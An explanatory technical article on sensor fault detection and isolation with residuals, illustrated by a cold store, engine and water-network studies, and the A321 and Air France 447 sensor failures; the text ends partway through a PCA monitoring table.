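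A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations over time. Jung (2020), in *Residual Generation Using Physically-Based Grey-Box Recurrent Neural Networks For Engine Fault Diagnosis*, gives the usual formula:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + r_t − ν), starting from S_0 = 0

The test raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold J. At every step, it subtracts a constant ν so that random errors don't build up. With ν = 0.15 and J = 3, the sum stays near zero while the thermometers agree, because each step takes away 0.15 on average. Once T1 reads 0.3 °C too high, each step adds 0.15 on average, and the test raises an alarm after about 20 minutes. If the errors in successive readings are independent, a false alarm occurs only about once a year. The formula detects only upward deviations, so engineers run a second sum on −r1 to detect downward ones.

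### Designing the residuals

In the cold store, the obvious comparisons produced useful patterns, but larger systems need comparisons that are deliberately designed. Structured residuals are a set in which each residual responds to some faults and not others, so the pattern of responses identifies the fault. Cao and Gertler credit the idea to a 1990 article by Gertler and Singer.

To make a residual ignore a fault, the designer combines existing residuals so that the fault's effects cancel. Suppose the company had only r1 and r2. An error of 1 °C in T1 changes them by 1 and 0.5. Taking r2 and subtracting half of r1 therefore removes T1 altogether, and the result is r3. In general, the designer looks for a list of weights w that satisfies

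wᵀB# = 0

where B# contains the columns of B for the faults to ignore. The same weights must give a nonzero result for every fault that the residual should detect. With *m* independent relations, a residual can generally ignore at most *m* − 1 faults. The cold store has two independent relations, since r3 follows from the other two. The calculation also shows why the company could not separate a meter fault from worse insulation. Both change r1 and r2 in the same proportion, 0 to 1, so any weights that cancel one also cancel the other.

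Designers record the intended responses in a structure matrix, a grid of 0s and 1s with a row for each residual and a column for each fault. Each column is therefore the signature of one fault. Cao and Gertler give an example with four faults and four residuals, which has these columns:

| Fault | Residuals that respond | Column, read from r1 down to r4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fault 1 | r2 and r3 | 0110 |
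| Fault 2 | r3 and r4 | 0011 |
| Fault 3 | r1 and r4 | 1001 |
| Fault 4 | r1 and r2 | 1100 |

A set of residuals is isolating if every column is different, as here. It is strongly isolating if no column turns into another when some of its 1s change to 0s. This can happen when a fault is too weak to push every residual over its threshold. For example, fault 1 has the signature 0110. If r3 stays below its threshold, the pattern becomes 0100, which matches no column. The operators then know that something is wrong but not what, which is better than confidently identifying the wrong fault. A simple way to make a set strongly isolating is to give every column the same number of 1s in different places. Varga uses "strongly isolating" differently, for sets that can identify any number of faults at once.

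The cold store with its second power meter is isolating but not strongly isolating. A fault in the first meter has the signature 0111, and worse insulation has 0110. If r4 fails to respond to a meter fault, the company will take a measurement fault for a real change and call in a builder. It can avoid this without buying anything, by also comparing the second meter with each thermometer:

r5 = E2 − 0.5(20 − T1)

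r6 = E2 − 0.5(20 − T2)

| | T1 faulty | T2 faulty | First meter faulty | Second meter faulty | Insulation worse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| r2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| r3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| r4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| r5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| r6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

No column can now turn into another by losing 1s. But the 20 °C figure for the outside air also comes from a thermometer, and an error in it would disturb r2, r3, r5 and r6, just as worse insulation does. To separate the two, the company would need a second outside reading, perhaps from a nearby weather station.

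The size of each response matters as well as its place in the pattern. Cao and Gertler compared two designs on simulated systems with one input and three outputs. One design made each residual ignore as many faults as possible. The other ignored fewer faults in order to make the weakest response as large as possible. With the weights in each residual scaled to a total length of 1, the second design raised the weakest response from 0.13 to 0.23 on the first system but lowered it from 0.53 to 0.47 on the second. Designers therefore have to compare the options for each system.

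Extra redundancy can also reduce noise. *Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Residual Generation Under Computational Constraints* (Åslund, 2026) gives an example in which two residuals respond equally to a fault and each has a noise variance of 3. Their random errors partly offset each other, so their average has a variance of 1 and responds to the fault just as strongly. However, a residual built from more equations usually responds to more faults, which makes it less useful for isolation (working out which fault caused the alarm).

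### Two ways to read a pattern

Suppose T1 drifts slowly upward, and r1 crosses its threshold some hours before r2. During those hours, the pattern in the original set of three residuals is 100, which matches no column.

The operator could instead use each alarm to rule out the explanations that cannot produce it. Assuming a single fault, the alarm from r1 leaves T1 and T2 as suspects, and the later alarm from r2 rules out T2. This gives a partial answer early because the operator draws no conclusion from a residual that has not responded. *Structural methods for analysis and design of large-scale diagnosis systems* (Frisk and Krysander, 2015) shows the same difference in a simulated fault. Elimination narrows four candidates to two at the first alarm and to one at the second, while column matching returns "unknown" until the second alarm.

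If T1 rises to 7 °C and all the residuals stay near zero, the readings are consistent with real warming, but there could still be a fault too small to push a residual over its threshold. An error of 3 °C in T1 alone would push r1 far over a threshold of 0.73 °C, so the company can safely conclude that most of the rise is real, unless one cause has affected several instruments together.

### What the equations and sensors allow

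Before building any residuals, a designer can work out which faults the available sensors could ever separate. Structural analysis does this using only a list of which unknown quantities appear in which equations. It needs no coefficients, so engineers can use it early in a design. The original cold store has four equations:

- e1: first thermometer reading = T
- e2: second thermometer reading = T
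- e3: power meter reading = E
- e4: E = 0.5(20 − T)

The only unknowns are T and E, so there are two more equations than needed. The analysis then looks for minimal redundant sets, which have exactly one more equation than unknowns. Removing any equation from such a set ends its redundancy. The three minimal sets here are {e1, e2}, {e1, e3, e4} and {e2, e3, e4}, which correspond to r1, r2 and r3.

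To test whether the company can separate worse insulation from a faulty meter, we remove the meter's equation, e3, and see whether the insulation's equation, e4, can still be checked. With one power meter it cannot, because E then appears only in e4 and can take whatever value makes e4 true. A second power meter adds another equation containing E, so e4 can be checked even without e3.

Frisk and Krysander apply this method to an electric motor with sensors for current, speed and torque. They consider a fault in each sensor and a change in the motor's electrical resistance. They find that engineers could isolate a fault in the speed or torque sensor, but could not tell a change in resistance from a faulty current sensor. The cold store had the same problem. The resistance appears only in the equation that links voltage to current and speed, which is also the only one that can check the current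 sensor. With a second current sensor, the motor has six minimal redundant sets, and four residuals are enough to isolate any single fault.

Engineers can use the same analysis to choose new sensors. For each fault they want to detect, it lists the quantities whose measurement would reveal the fault, and then finds the smallest set of quantities that includes at least one from every list. In one of Frisk and Krysander's examples, a single sensor on either of two quantities is enough to detect all four faults, but separating the faults as far as possible takes two sensors. For the motor, measuring the torque it produces or the torque of its load would have worked in place of the current sensor, so an engineer can pick whichever option is cheapest or most reliable.

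Large systems have far more possible residuals than anyone could use. Frisk and Krysander describe a truck engine model with 532 equations, seven possible faults and 1,436 minimal redundant sets. Removing the sets that respond to more faults than necessary leaves 32, and six of those are enough to isolate any single fault.

These results describe the best case, because the analysis ignores the numerical values in the equations. If cooling power hardly depended on room temperature, the structure of the cold store would be the same, but r2 and r3 would be almost useless for checking the thermometers. The analysis can also miss redundancy. If two sensors both measure the sum of the same two unknowns, their readings should always match, but counting gives two equations and two unknowns, so the analysis finds nothing to check. The result can also depend on how an engineer writes the equations.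 When Frisk and Krysander used one of the motor's equations to eliminate a variable, the new model was mathematically equivalent to the original, but the analysis gave a different answer about which faults were separable. They advise rearranging the equations as little as possible.

Limits on computation can further restrict which faults can be separated. Some software can solve equations only one at a time, and Åslund shows that under this limit, separation may work in only one direction. In his example, the first residual responds only to fault 2, and the second responds to both faults. An alarm from the first residual shows that fault 2 has occurred. No alarm can show that fault 1 has occurred, because a small fault 2 might trigger only the second residual.

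### Neural networks as residuals

Engineers rarely have a complete set of equations for a real system. In an actual cold store, people open doors, warm goods arrive and the cooling coils ice up. An engineer may know which quantities affect the cooling power without knowing the formula that relates them.

Jung fills the gap with neural networks and tests the method on the air path of a car engine. He starts from a minimal redundant set and sets one equation aside as the check. The remaining equations determine an order in which to calculate the unknowns. A neural network replaces each formula in this chain and receives only the inputs that the formula would have had. Jung trains the networks on data from normal operation, so he needs no examples of faults, which are rare. The residual is the difference between the sensor reading and the prediction.

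Restricting the inputs is meant to preserve the pattern of 1s and 0s. A network that predicts cooling power from T1 and the outside temperature does not receive T2's reading, so an error in that reading cannot affect the residual. A single network that received every signal might respond to any fault, so its alarms would not help isolate the cause.

A network learns a relation only for the conditions in its training data. If the next summer is hotter than any in those data, the prediction may be wrong and the residual may rise, even though every instrument works and the room obeys the same physics. The equation for the cold store does not have this weakness because it is a physical law that holds at any ordinary temperature, which is why the true state cancels.

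Mohammadi, Krysander and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems*, try to catch such cases by training several networks for each residual. Each network predicts a value and the variance of its own error. The average of these variances estimates the ordinary noise, and the spread between the networks' predictions indicates how unfamiliar the conditions are. If the spread is too large, the software reports "out of range" and ignores the residual. Otherwise, it compares the residual with a threshold of 2.576 times the estimated standard deviation, so the threshold rises when conditions are noisier. This multiplier aims for 1% false alarms. A residual above the threshold counts as a fault, while one below it gives "no conclusion" rather than a finding that the system is healthy.

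They tested the method on three systems. The table compares it to the same kind of residual with a fixed threshold and no check for unfamiliar conditions. Wrong alarms are the average share of the time that a residual responded to a fault it should have ignored. Missed alarms are the average share of the time that it did not respond to a fault it should have detected.

| System | Wrong alarms, fixed threshold | Wrong alarms, new method | Missed alarms, fixed threshold | Missed alarms, new method |
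| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two water tanks (simulated) | 14.1% | 2.2% | 21.1% | 43.8% |
| Exhaust treatment in a truck | 13.8% | 4.0% | 51.1% | 72.9% |
| Air path of a gasoline engine | 4.8% | 0.4% | 54.3% | 67.3% |

The new method avoided most of the wrong alarms but missed many more real ones. Mohammadi and colleagues put avoiding wrong alarms first because they diagnose faults by elimination. A single wrong alarm can rule out the true explanation, while a missed one only leaves more explanations to consider. That priority is reasonable for a lasting fault, which gives the residuals many chances to respond, but less reassuring for a fault that needs action within minutes. In the truck, even with all the residuals combined, "no fault" remained a possible explanation for about half the time that a fault was present.

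A fault can create unfamiliar conditions. In one of the truck tests, a blockage that the residual should have detected produced both alarms and "out of range" warnings. A large spread between the networks therefore doesn't show whether the readings fall outside the training data because the world has changed or because an instrument is faulty.

In the simulated tanks, one residual also kept responding to a partial blockage it should have ignored. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute this to the network learning correlations in the training data instead of the physical relation. Leaving out a sensor's reading keeps errors in that reading out of the residual, but a blockage changes how the remaining signals move together. One remedy is to add training data recorded during faults elsewhere in the system, as long as the part the residual covers was working normally.

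Another approach requires less knowledge of the system but gives a less specific diagnosis. *Data-Driven Diagnosis for Large Cyber-Physical-Systems with Minimal Prior Information* (Steude, Diedrich and colleagues, 2025) describes software that trains a neural network on normal data to reproduce the signals of each subsystem, such as a pump or a tank. The software flags a subsystem when the network reproduces its signals poorly. It then uses a map of how faults spread between subsystems to find likely origins, favoring those that could have caused many of the flagged problems. In simulations, its list of likely origins included the true one in 82% of cases, and it narrowed the search in 73%. But a subsystem includes both machinery and sensors, so someone still has to check which of them has changed.

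### Residuals written by a language model

Language models can now write the equations too. In *PIA*, Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour (2026) gave this task to an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The agent received a description of a water network and a year of normal records from its 43 signals, then proposed relations such as a balance between a tank's inflow, outflow and change in level. Software fitted the unknown coefficients to one part of the data and counted false alarms on another. It also shifted individual readings by half a standard deviation to check that the residual would respond. The agent revised its proposals until it judged them adequate, which took a little over three minutes on average. The finished detector is a fixed list of about twenty formulas that engineers can read, and it runs without the language model.

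The test data contained seven simulated attacks over three months. Attackers switched pumps or changed control settings, and in most cases hid the effects by replaying old readings or shifting current ones. These false readings are deliberate, but they look like measurement faults in the data. The agent's detectors scored an average F1 of 0.88, against 0.50 for the best of six statistical and neural methods. The other methods tended to detect the start of an attack but stop detecting it once false readings hid its effects. The residuals kept responding because the false readings no longer agreed with true ones nearby. In one attack, the pressure readings from two neighboring pumping stations didn't match.

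Testing against data mattered more than the description of the network. Agents that wrote residuals from the description alone lost up to 0.28 in F1. Agents that received the data without signal names still scored above 0.84, because they worked out which signals belonged to pumps and tanks from how the signals moved together. This is encouraging for poorly documented systems, although seven attacks on one network are a small test. The description did help the Opus detectors locate attacks. They traced every attack they detected to the right component with it, compared with 71% without it.

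Even when an alarm has been traced to a tank, the cause could be either a wrong level or a faulty level sensor. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues leave identifying the type of manipulation to future work. They also leave open how to revise the residuals when the plant changes. An operator can replace a single formula without touching the rest, but must first be sure that the plant has changed. If the operator instead refits the formula to readings from a broken sensor, the residual will return to zero and the fault will go undetected.

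## When structured residuals give the wrong answer

Structured residuals can mislead even when every formula is correct. The worst result is a measurement fault that produces the signature of a real change, because the company then adapts to the faulty readings instead of repairing the measurement.

### Faults too weak to complete their pattern

Suppose T1 in the cold store reads 1 °C too high and the company has set every threshold at 0.8. Then r1 is 1 and raises an alarm, but r2 is only 0.5, so the pattern is 100. The same pattern appeared for some hours when T1 drifted slowly upward. This time r2 will never reach the threshold, because the error stays at 1 °C.

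The trouble is partly that the residuals have different units. A threshold of 0.8 means 0.8 °C on r1 but 0.8 kW on r2, which takes a thermometer error of 1.6 °C to reach. An error between 0.8 and 1.6 °C in either thermometer gives the pattern 100, so the company can't tell which one is wrong. It would do better to base each threshold on the residual's own noise. If the random errors are 0.2 °C for the thermometers, as before, and 0.1 kW for the meter, then thresholds of 0.73 °C for r1 and 0.36 kW for r2 each give 1% false alarms. An error of 1 °C in T1 would then push each residual over its threshold on about 83% of readings. Smaller errors would still often leave the pattern incomplete.

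Nyberg and Frisk (2020), in *Model Based Diagnosis of Technical Processes*, trace the problem to the meaning of a 1 in the structure matrix. Strictly, a 1 means that every fault of that kind makes the residual respond. This can be true in a system without noise, but with noise, a threshold high enough to prevent false alarms misses small faults. They therefore replace most of the 1s with an X, meaning that the residual may respond. An alarm still rules out every fault marked 0 for that residual, but the absence of an alarm rules out only the faults still marked 1.

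The example has three tests and three possible faults. Fault 1 affects test 3, fault 2 affects tests 1 and 2, and fault 3 affects tests 2 and 3. In the looser version, only test 2's response to fault 3 is still marked 1. The table shows the possible explanations under each reading.

| Tests that respond | If affected tests must respond | If most of them only may respond |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | No fault | No fault, fault 1 or fault 2 |
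| 3 | Fault 1 | Fault 1 |
| 2 | No match | Fault 2 or fault 3 |
| 2 and 3 | Fault 3 | Fault 3 |
| 1 | No match | Fault 2 |
| 1 and 3 | No match | No match |
| 1 and 2 | Fault 2 | Fault 2 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | No match | No match |

Under the strict reading, the system counts as healthy when no test responds, even though a small fault 1 or 2 could be present. Under the looser reading, the diagnosis is fault 1 when only test 3 responds, because fault 3 should also have triggered test 2. If the designer was wrong about that, a weak fault 3 will be mistaken for fault 1. A 1 is safe only if even the smallest fault of that kind crosses the threshold. For example, a thermometer that can fail only through a broken wire, and then reads −40 °C, could keep its 1s.

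Nyberg and Frisk use the term "exoneration" for the assumption that a fault always shows. A thermometer stuck at 4 °C in a room at 4 °C satisfies every relation until the room's temperature changes, so satisfying them is weak evidence that the thermometer works. But if sticking at 4 °C is the only way it can fail, a single correct reading of 5 °C shows that it isn't faulty.

Some faults also show only under certain conditions. The worse insulation in the cold store adds 1.6 kW when the outside air is 20 °C but only 0.2 kW when it is 6 °C, too little for r2 or r3 to respond. Nyberg and Frisk give an example from a car engine, where the airflow past the throttle stops depending on the pressure behind it once that pressure drops below 53 kPa. Below that pressure, a residual based on this relation can't detect a small fault in the pressure sensor, even without noise.

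### Residuals that respond unevenly

A residual's coefficients can make it respond strongly to one fault and weakly to another. The first of the two systems that Cao and Gertler simulated has one input and three outputs, which should be 1.5, 7.5 and 6 times the input. The simplest residual for the second output is 7.5 times the input minus the output. An error of 1 in the input changes this residual by 7.5, but an error of 1 in the output changes it by only 1. An error in the output must therefore be 7.5 times as large as one in the input to cross the same threshold.

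The design described earlier, called max-min, lets each residual respond to more faults to strengthen its weakest response. Here, each max-min residual compares three quantities instead of two. The table gives the weakest response to an error in each quantity, with the coefficients scaled as before.

| Outputs as multiples of the input | Design | Input | First output | Second output | Third output |
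| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5, 7.5 and 6 | Two quantities per residual | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 1.5, 7.5 and 6 | Max-min | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 1.5, 1.6 and 1 | Two quantities per residual | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| 1.5, 1.6 and 1 | Max-min | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.48 |

Max-min helped only in the first system, where the multiples differ widely. The multiples in the second system are close together, so the simple comparisons were already balanced.

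A missing response also does more harm under max-min. With two quantities per residual, any two alarms identify the one quantity they share. With three, two alarms still leave two possible quantities, so all three affected residuals must respond. Cao and Gertler's simulations contained no noise, so they don't show which design would identify the right fault more often in practice.

### One cause, two wrong thermometers

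Now suppose damp gets into both thermometers and makes each read 3 °C too high. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables or biases several supposedly independent measurements. The table compares this failure with worse insulation.

| What happened | Real temperature | T1 | T2 | E | r1 | r2 | r3 | Pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both thermometers read 3 °C high | 4 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 011 |
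| The same, with a thermostat that uses T1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 011 |
| Insulation worsens | 4 | 4 | 4 | 9.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 011 |

In the first row, the thermometers show the same rise to 7 °C, and the cooling power is too high for a room that warm with sound walls. The company could reasonably conclude that the walls have started to leak, warming the room. It would then call a builder and throw away good food. With the thermostat, even the raw readings almost match those for worse insulation.

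The larger set of six residuals, with a second power meter, doesn't help, because errors in both thermometers together give the pattern 011011, and so does worse insulation. Cooler weather would again help, because the effect of the insulation would shrink, while a constant error of 3 °C in the thermometers would still produce 1.5 kW. The company could get an answer the same day by carrying in a thermometer of a different type.

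Common causes make double faults much more frequent than they would be if faults were independent. If each thermometer is faulty 1% of the time and the faults are independent, both are faulty at once 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of each thermometer's faults come from a cause that affects both, both are faulty at once about 0.11% of the time, or 11 times as often.

### Two frozen sensors on an Airbus A321

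The angle of attack is the angle at which a wing meets the air. If it gets too large, the wing stalls, so the flight computers of an Airbus A321 push the nose down when the measured angle passes a limit. Three movable vanes on the aircraft measure the angle. According to the *Interim Report* (2015) of the BFU, the German air accident investigation bureau, all three were working when an A321 with 109 people on board left Bilbao on 5 November 2014. About eight minutes later, vanes 1 and 2 froze at almost the same angle, around 4.5°.

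For several minutes this did no harm. But the limit falls as the aircraft speeds up, and it had dropped to 4.2° when the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot. The computers then pushed the nose down, and the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute. The commander took over, pulled the stick all the way back and leveled off about 4,000 feet below the highest point of the climb.

The computers rejected the one good sensor, vane 3, but that rejection came too late to cause the dive. It happened 62 seconds after the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, when the aircraft was already descending. The computers compare each vane with the average of all three and reject one that is too far off. As long as they accept vanes 1 and 2, they use only those two for their later calculations, so they were already using only the two bad vanes before they rejected vane 3.

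The wrong diagnosis then delayed the fix. An onboard fault message named the third sensor, and technicians on the ground suggested that the crew turn off its data unit if necessary. The crew tried this without success. Sixteen minutes later, after reviewing the readings, the technicians wrote that sensors 1 and 2 might have frozen. When the crew turned off the second unit, the control system switched to a mode without this protection. By then, the commander had been pulling the stick more than halfway back for almost an hour to stay level.

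Comparing vanes 1 and 2 could not have revealed the fault, because their readings agreed. Comparing each vane with its own earlier readings might have, since the recorded angle did not change for about an hour and a half. This check works best when the aircraft is maneuvering, because a stuck reading is hard to distinguish from a correct one when the true angle is steady. Airbus later developed flight-control software that is better at detecting blocked vanes, including several blocked at once.

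The manufacturer examined the three sensors while the BFU watched, and they found no damage or dirt that would explain the blockage. A US emergency directive, *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes*, attributes the blockage to water that froze inside two of the sensors. The European aviation safety agency (EASA) then ordered airlines to replace the captain's and first officer's sensors with a different make, designed to cope better with heavy rain. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2015-0087* (2015) still allowed one version of the old make in the standby position. An aircraft with two makes is less likely to lose all three sensors to the same weakness. However, the captain's and first officer's sensors are still the same make, and something outside the design can also cause several sensors to fail together. In a fatal Airbus A320 accident near Perpignan in 2008, two angle-of-attack sensors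 froze because water had entered them when workers rinsed the aircraft three days earlier.

### Three iced probes on Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the pitot probes of an Airbus A330 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. These tubes measure the pressure of the oncoming air, which is used to calculate airspeed. The A330 has three probes, each connected to its own computer for this calculation. The flight-control computers normally use the middle of the three speeds. If one speed differs too much from the others, the flight-control computers reject it and average the remaining two, and if those two disagree, they reject both. If all three probes iced up in the same way, their speeds could pass all these checks, although a separate rule detects a sudden drop in the speed being used.

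On flight 447, the measured speeds did disagree, so the redundant sensors revealed the fault. The speed displays were wrong for about a minute at most. The autopilot disconnected, and the control system switched to a mode with fewer protections, but no message clearly indicated that the measured speeds were inconsistent. The pilots noticed the loss of speed indications but did not call for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. The pilot flying raised the nose, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died.

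The stall then produced the opposite error, when a rule meant to catch bad measurements hid a real and dangerous change. The A330's software treats the angle-of-attack readings as invalid when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, because the vanes need enough airflow to work. This rule prevents false stall warnings, but the measured speeds fell below 60 knots during the stall, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalled.

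A check based on different physics could reveal icing even if all three probes agreed. The aircraft also measures its speed over the ground with inertial sensors, and the difference between ground speed and airspeed is the wind. Suppose an A330 is flying at 35,000 feet and Mach 0.8 (0.8 times the speed of sound) into a 30-knot headwind. If ice reduces the recorded speed to Mach 0.3, the calculated wind becomes an implausible 249-knot tailwind. But a 20-knot icing error would look like an ordinary change in the wind, so this check can catch only large faults.

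### Several faults at once

Two faults can cancel each other in one residual and leave the signature of a third. Suppose the cold store is still at 4 °C, but T1 reads 3 °C high and the power meter reads 1.5 kW low. The readings are 7, 4 and 6.5, and the residuals are 3, 0 and −1.5. This is the pattern 101, the signature of a fault in T2. The company would get the same readings if the room had warmed to 7 °C and T2 read 3 °C low, so it would replace T2, which is working, and trust T1's false reading.

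The errors don't have to cancel exactly. With thresholds of 0.8, a meter that reads anywhere from 0.8 to 2.3 kW low gives the same pattern. A fault can also hide a real change completely. If worse insulation adds 1.6 kW while the meter reads 1.6 kW low, all three residuals stay at zero.

Nyberg and Frisk advise using an X for every combination of faults unless the designer knows that the faults can't cancel. The operator can then treat each alarm as a list of possible causes, at least one of which must be responsible, and look for the smallest sets that include a cause from every list. In the pattern 011, the possible causes are T1, the meter and the insulation for r2, and T2, the meter and the insulation for r3. The smallest explanations are the meter alone, the insulation alone, or both thermometers together, which is the common-cause failure that a table of single faults leaves out.

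The residual pattern doesn't show which explanation is right. A common rule is to prefer the explanation with the fewest faults, but on the A321 that would have meant blaming the one good vane. The rule makes sense when faults are independent. If the two thermometers are the same model and hang on the same damp wall, they could fail together, so the company should check both before it calls a builder.

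The number of combinations also grows quickly. Nyberg and Frisk consider a system of 20 components, each of which can work or fail in either of two ways. That gives 3²⁰ possible states, or about 3.5 billion. If at most two components fail at once, there are only 801:

1 + 20 × 2 + 190 × 4 = 801

The terms count the healthy state, the single faults and the double faults. There are 190 pairs, and each pair can fail in four ways. A table of 801 columns is manageable, but it has no column for three iced probes. Searching for the smallest explanations avoids the table, but Nyberg and Frisk's method for doing this allows only two states for each component, so it can't distinguish a stuck thermometer from a biased one.

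### Faults that cause real changes

When a thermostat follows a faulty T1 and cools the room to 1 °C, someone who compares each reading with last month's will blame T2. They will replace it and find that the new thermometer also reads 1 °C. The residuals still identify T1, as shown earlier.

That diagnosis is correct but incomplete, because the food really is at 1 °C. The T2 and power records from this period are accurate measurements of an unusually cold room, and only the T1 records are wrong. If the company deletes the whole period as faulty, it loses good data. If it retrains the model on T1, the model learns to associate 4 °C with how food keeps at 1 °C.

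The residuals can also be wrong while the room is cooling down. When T1 first jumps to 7, the thermostat might raise the cooling power to 12 kW before the room has had time to change. The residuals are then 3, 5.5 and 4, which gives 111, a pattern that no single fault in the table can produce. The equation for E assumes a steady temperature, and extra cooling power breaks that assumption. A better equation includes the heat that leaves the room and its contents as they cool:

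E = 0.5(20 − T) − C × (rate of change of T)

C is the heat needed to warm the room and its contents by 1 °C. With this equation, r3 returns to zero and the pattern is 110 again. But the rate of change is calculated from the differences between successive readings, and these differences are noisy, so the thresholds have to be higher and small faults are harder to find.

On the A321, a real change in speed made the computers' faulty reaction stronger. EASA explains that the aircraft speeds up as its nose drops, which lowers the limit on its angle of attack. The frozen reading is then even further above the limit, so the computers keep pushing the nose down.

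### Outdated models and unlisted changes

The table of signatures has a column for worse insulation, but it may not have one for other changes to the cold store. If workers start leaving the door open and the warm air adds 1.6 kW to the cooling load, the pattern is 011. The instruments and walls are fine, but the table lists only a broken meter or worse insulation as explanations because nobody thought to include an open door.

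Engineers can separate more causes by adding residuals, even without new sensors. In *Design and Selection of Additional Residuals to Enhance Fault Isolation*, Ng, Frisk and Krysander (2020) tried this on a simulated turbocharged petrol engine with seven sensors. They considered 11 faults, including air leaks, a stuck valve and four sensor faults. The original seven residuals each compared one sensor with a model of the whole engine. The researchers made new ones by feeding measured values into the model in place of its own estimates, so that a residual could bypass part of the engine and be unaffected by faults there. This gave 441 candidates, and an algorithm chose 14 of them.

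By their count, the original seven residuals could isolate one fault, and all 21 together could isolate five. That one fault was an error in the throttle position, but their results show that it did not trigger any of the original seven, so an alarm from them could only rule it out.

The results for an air leak near the filter and a faulty airflow sensor are more relevant here, because one is a real change in the engine and the other is a measurement fault. At first, both triggered the same single residual. Two of the new residuals respond to the faulty sensor but not to the leak, so an alarm from either rules out the leak. But every residual that responds to the leak also responds to the faulty sensor. When there is a leak, the only evidence against a sensor fault is the lack of an alarm from those two residuals, and a weak sensor fault could also fail to trigger them. The simulation also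 covered only one fault at a time. Adding residuals also increases the chance of a false alarm. If each residual independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one rises from 7% with 7 residuals to 19% with 21.

When no listed cause fits the alarms, the software can report an unknown fault instead of choosing the nearest match. Nyberg and Frisk's table allows for this by including rows without a match. But the software would never report the open door as an unknown fault, because it produces the same alarm pattern as another cause on the list.

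Defining faults broadly covers more possibilities but makes the faults harder to separate. In the cold store, for example, the weather reliably separates worse insulation from a meter fault only if "meter fault" means a constant offset, and a drifting meter then fits neither explanation. Nyberg and Frisk discuss a similar choice between an arbitrary sensor fault and a change in one constant of the system. When both fit, they favor the changed constant, because an arbitrary error is unlikely to match its effects so closely. For the cold store, this would mean suspecting the insulation if the extra power follows the weather for weeks.

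Software can also give a location for a fault that nobody has listed. In *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals*, Jung (2019) simulated two connected water tanks and used seven networks with restricted inputs, like those in Jung's engine tests. An alarm from a network meant that something covered by its equations had changed. Limiting the inputs also reduces smearing, in which one faulty reading disturbs the residuals of healthy sensors.

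Jung then simulated a leak in the first tank. Two residuals responded, and the equations they shared left two candidates, a change in the tank's water balance, which a leak would cause, and a fault in its outflow sensor. A third residual should have responded to the leak and distinguished the two, but it hardly moved, perhaps because its network was not accurate enough. Ruling out every fault that should have triggered a residual that did not respond would have eliminated both candidates. In a second test, with a blocked outlet pipe, the candidates were again a real change, in the flow out of the second tank, and a measurement fault, in the sensor for its water level. Another residual jumped briefly when the blockage began, and detecting that jump would have identified the pipe.

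In both tests, the method had no examples of faults but still narrowed the search to two places, which would help a technician. But it did not show whether the system had changed or a sensor had failed. As with other trained residuals, unfamiliar conditions, such as an ordinary change in how people use the tanks, could also trigger an alarm.

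## Finding the faulty input with models learned from past data

Building structured residuals requires knowing how the measurements relate. Jung's neural networks needed no formulas, but they still needed a list of which quantities affect which. A chemical plant with hundreds of sensors or a credit model with hundreds of columns may have no such list. Engineers can instead learn from reference data how the inputs normally move together. When a new record doesn't fit, they look for the input that breaks the pattern.

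### Principal component monitoring

The usual method is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of inputs varies most. *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control* (Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues, 2013) reports that PCA has been a standard way to monitor industrial processes since the early 1990s.

Suppose the cold store's owners never worked out the equation for cooling power, but have a year of normal records, all from times when the outside air was at 20 °C. The room's temperature varied around 4 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C. The method has four steps:

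1. Scale each input by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. A thermometer reading of 7 °C becomes 3. The cooling power averages 8 kW with a standard deviation of 0.5 kW, so 6.5 kW becomes −3.
2. Calculate how strongly each pair of scaled inputs varies together, and put the results in a covariance matrix. The eigenvectors of this matrix are the principal components, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance along its component.
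3. Keep the components with the largest eigenvalues as the columns of a matrix P. They span the model space, which contains the normal patterns. The remaining directions form the residual space.
4. Split each new record x into a part in the model space, x̂ = PPᵀx, and a part in the residual space, x̃ = x − x̂.

One component is enough for the cold store. It is (1, 1, −1)/√3, because a warmer room raises both thermometer readings and lowers the cooling power. If we ignore random errors, normal records have a projection of zero onto the residual space.

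The software then calculates two numbers for each record. The squared prediction error (SPE) measures how badly the record breaks the normal pattern, and T² measures how extreme it is within that pattern:

SPE = sum of x̃ᵢ² over all inputs

T² = sum of tₗ²/λₗ over the components kept

Here tₗ is the record's position along component l. An alarm sounds when either number passes a limit. With one component, a limit of about 6.6 on T² gives false alarms on 1% of records.

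| What happened | Scaled T1, T2, E | SPE | T² | Contribution of T1 | Contribution of T2 | Contribution of E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The room warms to 7 °C | 3, 3, −3 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T1 reads 3 °C high | 3, 0, 0 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| The power meter reads 1.5 kW high | 0, 0, 3 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Both thermometers read 3 °C high | 3, 3, 0 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

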